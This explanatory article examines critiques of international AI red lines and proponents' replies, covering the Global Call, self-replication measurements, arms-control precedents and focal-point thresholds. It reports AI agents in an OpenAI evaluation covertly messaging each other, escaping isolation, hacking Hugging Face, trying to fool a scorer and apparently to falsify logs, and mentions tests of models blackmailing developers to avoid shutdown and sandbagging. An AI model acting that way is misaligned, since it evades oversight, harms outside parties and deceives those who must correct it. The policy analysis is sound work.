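# Critiques of international AI red lines and the replies of their proponents

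## What are international AI red lines, and who objects to them?

International AI red lines are uses or behaviours of artificial intelligence that governments would agree never to permit. Proponents want a short list of things that nobody may do, whatever the benefit, and often compare it with the bans on biological and chemical weapons. No worldwide treaty contains such a list, though there are regional laws, non-binding statements and company promises. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched on 22 September 2025, urges governments to agree on a list by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was asking countries for a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

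### Uses, behaviours and thresholds

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). Its FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Red lines therefore differ from most regulation, which weighs a danger against a benefit and allows the activity on conditions.

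A use red line bans something people do with AI. The usual example is handing an AI system the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A behaviour red line bans AI systems that do, or can do, a certain thing, such as copying themselves without authorization. Under a use line, the system may keep the ability and the person who misuses it commits the offence, whereas a behaviour line requires the developer to build a system that will not do the thing even when a user asks for it.

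In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues illustrate the difference between red lines on AI use and on AI behaviour with an AI agent that can access people's webcams. The agent must not spy through them, even if spying would help it with a legitimate request. The group expects governments to enforce use lines mainly by penalising violations afterwards, as with most law on human conduct, while behaviour lines may also need design requirements before release, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It says a good line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but concedes that some of its nine examples fall short, for instance because countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

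The same harm can call for both a use line and a behaviour line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an explainer on the AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, gives impersonation as an example. The use line forbids people from directing an AI system to mimic somebody. The behaviour line requires that the system never claim to be human and that it resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards).

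A threshold is a measurable point at which a rule starts to apply, and that rule need not be a ban. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asked governments to register every AI model and training run above a certain level of computing power or capability. A developer who crossed that threshold would have to register, but the model would not be forbidden.

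In practice people conflate bans and thresholds, because a ban often needs a threshold inside it. For example, nobody can apply a ban on AI that persuades better than human experts until someone has measured how well experts persuade. Companies' thresholds also sometimes lead to something close to a ban. OpenAI's rule for models above a critical level of cyber-offence is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The Global Call's organisers cite this rule as a behaviour line already in operation. It is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. Unlike a prohibition "under any circumstances", the halt ends once the safeguards exist.

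### Declarations, treaties and company policies

The legal form of a red line matters as much as its wording. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can set up an inspectorate. The inspectorate created by the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. AI has one treaty so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not list forbidden systems.

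On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a political declaration, a public commitment by governments that has no legal force. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls for companies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before deployment. It also calls for UN members to explore an institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it sets no thresholds. Its 22 original signatories include the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada and Australia. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the declaration creates no agency and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

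Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy setting out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. In November 2026, six states and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), promising to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The signatories set no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

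Countries and regional bodies can also set red lines in their own laws. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, including public social scoring, which means rating citizens on their conduct. The ban is legally binding, but only where EU law applies.

### What the Global Call asks for

The IDAIS statement proposed five red lines in 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these. The Global Call, published eighteen months later, had far more signatories and was less specific.

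That text has fewer than 200 words. The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment, human rights violations and growing difficulty in keeping human control. They urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but do not name anything that governments should prohibit.

The Global Call's FAQ has examples. These are the ten that the organisers listed in mid-2026, in shortened form:

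| Example line | Kind | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Killing without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | AI for social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Impersonation | Use | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human |
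| Children's safety | Use | AI-made child sexual abuse material; manipulative contact with minors |
| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with AI that out-persuades experts |
| Cyberattack | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Mass-destruction weapons | Behaviour | Deployment of systems that help to develop them |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Development or deployment of systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorization |
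| Termination | Behaviour | Development of systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control |

The four behaviour lines apply at different points. As the example is worded, a company could build a model that helps with weapons design without crossing the weapons line, provided it did not release the model, but the termination line would prohibit the company from building an unstoppable system at all.

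The organisers say they endorse none of the ten, and that the exact lines must come out of talks between scientists and diplomats. This drew a charge of vagueness on launch day, when Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* (2025) remarked that the organisers had left the hard part, the details, to governments. A year later, the organisers were more specific in CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, until developers can do it safely.

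The text and the FAQ also describe the deadline differently. The text demands an agreement with working enforcement by the end of 2026. The FAQ suggests a path that would produce a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a ministerial statement launching them, by that date. A binding treaty, national licensing laws and a verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later. Governments were already discussing one of the ten examples, autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they agreed only to continue talks until 2028, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

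By mid-2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations as signatories. The individuals include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. They also include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. These four signed as individuals, and none of their companies has signed.

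The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models, all signed as institutions. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed as an individual. The organisers warn that their FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views, which seems prudent because the signatories include both PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

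### Who objects

Some critics, the most powerful of them the United States government, think red lines go too far. Days after the Call's launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies at centralized control of AI (Axios, 2025). He gave his reasons five months later in Delhi. Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argues that governance has to be local, because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". A related complaint is that rules for dangers that have not yet appeared may fit badly when they do, and may stop useful work in the meantime.

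President Trump took the same position at the UN in September 2026, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation. El Cronista's *UN* also reports his announcement that US government documents would now say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could cause confusion, because people who want to ban superintelligence use the word in its older sense, for AI far beyond humans at nearly all mental tasks, while the new American usage also covers ordinary chatbots.

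Other critics think red lines do too little. One reader of the launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), was disappointed that the text never mentions extinction. Another replied that extinction might be too vague an idea for such a document. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, reacted similarly to the leaders who spoke at the UN in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, welcomes their calls for pacing and coordination but insists that practical solutions are needed. Some red-line campaigners make similar criticisms. CeSIA, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth.

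Other critics think red lines target the wrong harms, but they disagree about which harms are the right ones. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" before the UN Security Council, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, among others, has long argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI systems harm now. Human rights advocates are divided on this. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on 7 September 2026, and his examples were an AI that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, noted that both have precedents in recent incidents and published tests.

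Meeting one of these objections can strengthen another. An inspectorate strong enough to enforce the Paris Call would be the sort of centralized control that Kratsios rejects. Adding "extinction" to the campaign's text would please the disappointed LessWrong reader, but the White House would see it as the fixation it objects to. Giving more weight to present harms would create problems too, because governments cause some of those harms. Gizmodo questioned whether Washington would ever accept a line on surveillance, given reports that its intelligence agencies resented AI companies' limits on domestic spying.

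Sometimes one person's objections are in tension with each other. In the Delhi speech that condemned centralized control, Kratsios also told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining purely symbolic international efforts. These objections are consistent if they concern different agreements, one binding and one not, but they could hardly both apply to the same agreement. Other objections are easier to combine. Someone who finds a red line too vague, for example, will usually expect it to be unenforceable for that reason.

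## Is it too early to ban things AI cannot yet do?

The objection that red lines come too early applies to only some of the Global Call's examples. People already use AI to impersonate others and to make child sexual abuse material, so a ban on either would hardly be premature. The dispute is about lines such as the one on self-replication, an ability researchers have mostly seen in simplified tests, and about catastrophes that have not happened.

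### The case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which would be a waste of effort because nobody had landed there yet. Ng was referring to machines that turn evil, not the autonomous weapons that diplomats had begun to discuss at the UN the year before. People have since applied his comparison to many kinds of AI danger.

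The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change society greatly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because firms and institutions are slow to reorganise around a new tool. If they are right, governments will usually have time to see a problem and respond. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators afterwards brought in new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

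Narayanan and Kapoor worry that rules written too early will fix categories that describe the technology wrongly, because it is still changing. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk", for example, treats software that decides claims the same as software that only scans paper forms. If a law's requirements depend only on whether a decision is fully automated, firms have little reason to develop partial forms of human oversight, because those would carry the same burdens as no oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation as such, and they call the trade-off between regulation and innovation false.

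Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the worst danger exists. This is catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent. They call the risk speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before giving it control of anything important.

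Finally, bans can be hard to undo. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up essay by the same two authors, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the United States restricted encryption software in the 1990s. The government imposed export controls, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A treaty would probably be harder to repeal than those controls, since one government can leave it but cannot rewrite it alone.

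Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of early bans, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They would counter AI-written phishing emails with mail filters, browser protections and staff training, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or forbidding them to publish model weights (the learned numbers that anyone could then download and run). They reckon that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so nonproliferation delays access only briefly and leaves society exposed when it fails.

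Not every red line is a nonproliferation measure, though. A ban on letting AI decide a nuclear launch, for example, doesn't stop anyone from having a model. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules, so their argument is much stronger against behaviour lines than against use lines, and strongest against lines that forbid developing a system at all. The 2026 essay judges how extraordinary such a ban would be by whether it restricts people on the basis of anticipated harm, whether the burden falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, and whether the government bypasses normal lawmaking to impose it. A ban on models that could help to make weapons would meet the first two criteria, but not the third if it were imposed by a treaty that parliaments had debated and ratified.

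### Too soon to know, too late to change

Both sides of this dispute describe a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission on motoring identified dust from untarred roads as the most serious problem, and its members could not have been expected to foresee smog or suburbs.

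The dilemma does not support early bans in general, since the commission might have chosen a limit on dust as its early red line. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. Critics of red lines reply that a treaty is hard to correct, while supporters say the same of a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by about a hundred experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a closely related problem that it calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove needless or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared when the danger arrives, or protection may no longer be possible, for example after a sudden leap in what AI can do. Collingridge described control slipping away gradually as people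 come to depend on the technology, whereas in the report's dilemma the decisive evidence may come only with an accident.

The report described two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to set up early-warning systems that trigger protective measures when new evidence appears. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so that missing evidence counts against the developer.

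### The replies

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defend early bans mainly by pointing to irreversible harm. A government can lift a needless ban, as the United States did with encryption, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory, adds that people have usually learned to handle powerful technologies by making mistakes, and may not get that chance with AI. This argument works well for the red lines on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but does little to justify the one on impersonation.

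Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some policies are irreversible too. They fear that nonproliferation would concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, which would then have strong reasons to keep it that way. Since both the harm and the concentration of power may be hard to undo, the proponents' reply succeeds only if the harm is much worse.

A second reply is that Collingridge's dilemma favors acting quickly. A ban is easiest to adopt before anyone profits from what it forbids, because no company has customers to lose and no army has built its plans around the technology. This is persuasive up to a point, but people also fight for profits they only expect to make.

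An if-then commitment, like OpenAI's rule on cyber-offence, answers the charge of speculation more directly, because it binds only if the capability appears. If the sceptics are right, the tests never find it and the rule requires little beyond the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor already favour early-warning systems as a policy that helps however AI develops, so the two camps could agree on such commitments. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 reply, notes that AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not know about. This is a difficulty for if-then rules, which cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for.

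### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a capability would do 100 units of harm if it appeared and nobody controlled it, and a ban imposes a burden of 2 units through lost benefits and enforcement. A ban adopted early prevents the harm 80% of the time. A ban adopted after the capability appears prevents it only 30% of the time, because companies already rely on the capability or the damage has begun. An if-then commitment imposes a burden of 0.5 units through regular testing, plus the ban's 2 units if the capability appears. It prevents the harm 60% of the time, since the tests may miss something.

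If the capability has a 10% chance of appearing, the early ban brings a certain loss of 2 units and a 10% chance of losing 20 more through harm it fails to prevent, for an expected loss of 4 units. Waiting brings no loss at first but a 10% chance of losing 72 units later (2 from the late ban and 70 from harm), for an expected loss of 7.2. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

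| Chance that the capability appears | Early ban | If-then commitment | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

With these numbers, waiting is best if the chance is below about 1.7%, the if-then commitment is best between about 1.7% and 6.8%, and the early ban is best above about 6.8%.

There is a general rule for choosing between an early ban and waiting. Write *p* for the chance that the capability appears, *c* for the cost of the ban, *H* for the harm, and *e* and *l* for the chances that an early and a late ban work. The early ban has the lower expected loss when

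*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c* / (*H* × (*e* − *l*)).

In the example the right-hand side is 2 / (100 × 0.5), or 0.04, so the early ban beats waiting once *p* passes about 4%. That threshold would rise to about 17% if late bans worked 70% of the time instead of 30%, or to about 29% if the ban cost 20 units instead of 2. It would fall to about 0.4% if the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation. They argue that nobody can estimate *p*, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. That disagreement is a serious problem if the guesses run from 0.5% to 10%, because the answer changes within that range. It matters less if they run from 10% to 50%, where the early ban is the better choice throughout, at least with the example's other numbers. But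 those numbers are guesses too. Anyone who sets *H* high enough, as people do when they count all the lives that extinction would prevent, can justify banning almost anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor remark that calculations with infinite stakes tend to give absurd results. They also think restrictions might make catastrophes more likely by weakening society's defences. If so, *e* would be smaller than *l*, and the early ban would be the worse choice at every value of *p*.

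### Self-replication: forecasts and measurements

Self-replication is the best test of the objection, because people once called it speculative and have since measured it. The Global Call's organisers justified their deadline by citing a forecast that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The experts surveyed thought AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, and their median date was 2027.

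The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has been measuring the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 evaluations from a set called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

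That is a steep rise in the average, but the models struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access to them. They did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. The institute judged that they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. So late 2025, the forecast's earliest date, seems to have been too early.

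The tests are also better at ruling out self-replication than at proving it possible, because UK AISI tests the component skills one at a time, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. A model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all may still be unable to. UK AISI also cautions that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

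In October 2026 Anthropic reported newer tests on internet-connected gadgets such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could carry out many of the steps of self-replication but had trouble completing the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, one of the companies that signed the Global Call. Anthropic projected that small models would replicate on their own by the end of 2026, the Global Call's deadline, if they kept improving at their historical rate.

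If Anthropic is right, the experts' median forecast of 2027 will prove about right or slightly late. But Anthropic's projection is based on simplified tests, and such trends can stall at the hard final steps, where the models AISI tested were weakest. The speed of past progress is more certain. In early 2023 the best model failed nearly every component task, and less than four years later some models could do the whole sequence in an easy setting. Negotiating a treaty could easily take that long, so governments that waited until the danger was certain would probably start too late to ban it in advance.

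This does not make the ban the right remedy. Anthropic warned that self-replicating models would be hard to stop because there would be no central switch to turn them off, which is the irreversible harm that red-line campaigners fear. But it also expected such models to spread slowly, on poorly secured devices, and it advised strengthening the security of those devices. Narayanan and Kapoor would have recommended the same.

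### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was measuring how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards, and that most of the activity came from a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but without any human telling them to, they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and entered the systems of other companies.

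Ajeya Cotra was one of the outside investigators, who came from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. She reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that 700 of them worked on the attack. The agents had already found a trick for producing the answers to their test, which Cotra had assumed they were after. They assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI says that its scorer made no such check, so the agents gained no marks from the break-in.

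The July episode is awkward for the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, but the model that caused the trouble had not been deployed. They expected that a system that pursued its goal too literally would fail its early tests and be redesigned, but the harm happened during a test and reached another company. They also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. The July agents were ineffective in that they gained nothing, but they still took over other people's servers.

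Some of the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, however. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also says its existing monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been switched on for these evaluations. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines without an internet connection. This suggests an engineering failure with known remedies, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

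OpenAI describes agents breaking into servers and sharing passwords, but not a model copying itself onto an outside machine to survive, so the incident is also not evidence of self-replication. It doesn't prove that AI systems will seize power either. Cotra's personal view is that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack "feels like" more than half the way to a full takeover, starting with the AI company itself. This is an informed impression of a trend, and it depends on the next jump being as large as the last.

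The independent inquiry was also limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July, after that period. Cotra says the investigators found agents trying to falsify their own logs and cannot rule out that some succeeded after the 13th.

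Even if adopted beforehand, the Global Call's red line on cyberattacks would probably not have covered the OpenAI case, because it concerns only the "uncontrolled release" of agents and OpenAI had released nothing. Critics can count this as an early rule that misdescribed the danger. The 2024 IDAIS line against seriously damaging cyberattacks by AI systems acting on their own comes much closer, though the seriousness of the damage is open to argument. This older line states what an AI system must not do, so its drafters did not have to guess at which stage of development the system would do it.

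An if-then commitment, a promise to act when a capability appears, does little good if the people who see the capability do not tell those who made the promise. The months before the breach illustrate this risk. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The 60% success rate for an if-then commitment in the worked example may therefore be too high unless somebody outside the company is also watching.

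### Lasers and autonomous weapons

Blinding lasers are the usual example of a weapon that governments banned in time. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban came before any army was known to have used such a weapon in war, and it has largely held. But the United States already had several in development, and a Chinese state company had offered one for sale. The negotiators therefore knew what they were banning, unlike the drafters of a red line on superhuman persuasion or runaway AI.

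Even so, the laser ban is a good answer to the worry about misdescription. Its drafters defined the banned weapons by their intended effect, permanent blindness, and not by the type of laser. So armies have kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, and the ban still covers designs that nobody had thought of in 1995.

The same convention has hosted talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, since 2014, but this early start has not produced a ban. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to control the last 500 metres of their approach to a target, and that semi-autonomous drones were among those that killed or injured civilians in Sudan in 2026. Activists say that drones able to strike without human direction have already been used in some conflicts, though the Los Angeles Times adds that armies have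 not yet deployed them widely.

When the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to start negotiating a rule book. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings before an all-night session ended on 21 November with the extension to 2028. The extension leaves open whether an accord would be legally binding. The chairman, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, defended it as a "concrete result" that would help settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate.

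The negotiations on blinding lasers and autonomous weapons took place under the same treaty and the same consensus rule, so the forum and its rules cannot explain their different results. Timing explains only part of the difference. When the talks on autonomous weapons began, such weapons were still mostly a prospect, as blinding lasers had been. But the large military powers expected autonomous weapons to be valuable, while few generals saw much need for a laser that only blinded people. Two cases are too few to prove the point, but they suggest that an early ban is easy to agree on only when no powerful state expects to want the technology later.

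By that standard, some AI red lines look much easier than others. Hardly any government or company wants an AI system that copies itself without permission, but developers have strong commercial reasons to build one that improves itself. The Global Call's example line on self-replication covers both in a single sentence.

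## Are the lines too vague, and too easy to move?

The Global Call's line on self-replication would also forbid systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without authorization. Each government that signed it would have to decide how much improvement is significant. Critics complain that nobody can tell when someone has crossed a line worded like this, and that whoever drew it can redraw it once it becomes inconvenient.

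### The argument between Habryka and Segerie

The fullest public argument about vagueness was between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and is a lead organiser of the Global Call. Both want stricter rules for AI. In *Charbel Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie had celebrated a UN Security Council debate in which almost every member favoured regulation or red lines. In October 2025 Habryka commented that he was glad of the project overall, but that "none of these lines seem very red to me".

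Habryka first criticized a line that Guterres had proposed to the Council, that AI should never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Current models already help a would-be bioweapon maker a little, so Habryka asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie answered that the line was Guterres's, not the campaign's, and that some proposed red lines are useless or worse.

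Habryka then went through the eight examples the campaign listed at the time. He wrote that people already use AI for mass surveillance and impersonation, and that the line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably already been crossed. To show how little the format rules out, he made up three more lines. They would ban AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates inaccurate things, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies and hoped Segerie would agree, but they would have fit in the FAQ. He expected trouble later because signatories had endorsed drastically different things.

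The organisers have since added two examples, which differ a good deal in clarity. A court can recognise AI-made child sexual abuse material without any threshold, but applying the line on superhuman persuasion requires one.

Segerie said that the campaign had left the lines open on purpose, because putting a specific one in the text would probably have killed the project, and even the core team could not agree on wording. He also argued that the Call was more than a request for regulation because it asks for an international agreement, for hard prohibitions instead of a duty to run tests, and only for unacceptable risks. These features separate it from most AI laws, but they don't fully answer the water example, since governments could also agree on an international ban there. Only the word "unacceptable" excludes that example, and people disagree about what is unacceptable.

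Segerie did better when he offered sharper candidates, some of them from company policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows what a sharper line can look like. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to a person with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. This definition specifies the person, the baseline and the outcome, so Habryka's point about small amounts of help no longer applies, although "meaningful" still leaves room for argument. The "Critical" level for self-improvement is harder to use. One of its two tests is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months, so no one could confirm that a model had met it until the acceleration was already months old.

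### Focal points, aeroplanes and reactors

Habryka complained that models keep getting better at the self-replication tests and that he could see no "Schelling threshold" along the way. The economist Thomas Schelling described such points, now usually called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange a place, and many chose Grand Central Station because each expected the other to think of it. He later applied the idea to war, arguing that enemies can keep to a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, while a rule of "some gas" would require them to settle how much, where and against whom.

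A few AI red lines have a natural zero of this kind. For example, an AI system either has the authority to launch a nuclear weapon or it does not. But capabilities such as hacking come in degrees, and each small increase looks hardly worse than the last, so a government that would react to a flagrant breach may not react to a marginal one.

Segerie accepted that there was a grey area, but said that people can create a threshold where there is no obvious one. In aviation and nuclear power, he said, the accepted risk is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. Regulators could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower, but what matters is that they chose one. A technical body could define the measurements and revise them as the science changes, which would keep such details out of the treaty. Schelling's theory allows for this, because a line can become focal just because everybody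 knows it, as drivers know a speed limit of 50 km/h although nothing special happens at that speed.

The aviation figure is less arbitrary than Segerie suggested, however. Regulators ask that any single failure able to destroy an airliner be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and they got this number from accident records. Airliners had been suffering roughly one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

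10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Nobody can repeat this calculation for an AI takeover or an AI-designed pandemic, because neither has happened.

Nuclear power is the closer comparison. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency reliably by counting them, so they multiply the chances of smaller failures. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails one time in 100, the two should coincide once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. American regulators use Segerie's figure, 1 in 10,000 a year, as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. But five power reactors have melted down, at least in part, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where the same earthquake cut the outside power supply and set off the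 tsunami that knocked out the backup generators.

AI developers have the same problem with shared causes, and they have far fewer known failure rates to multiply. Engineers know how often pumps fail because they have watched thousands of them. A frontier model's safeguards include monitors and isolated test environments, and a model that is good enough at hacking might defeat both in the same way. A model may also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for research.

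Repeated testing can fill part of the gap. If a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Laboratories run agents by the thousand, so this is practical for behavior such as trying to break out of a test environment, but it can't work for a catastrophe that could happen only once. Segerie's comparison therefore supports a conventional limit on how often a system attempts forbidden things. It gives little support to the most ambitious line he offered Habryka, a ban on deploying any system that an expert panel judges to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone, because the panel would have only its members' opinions to go on.

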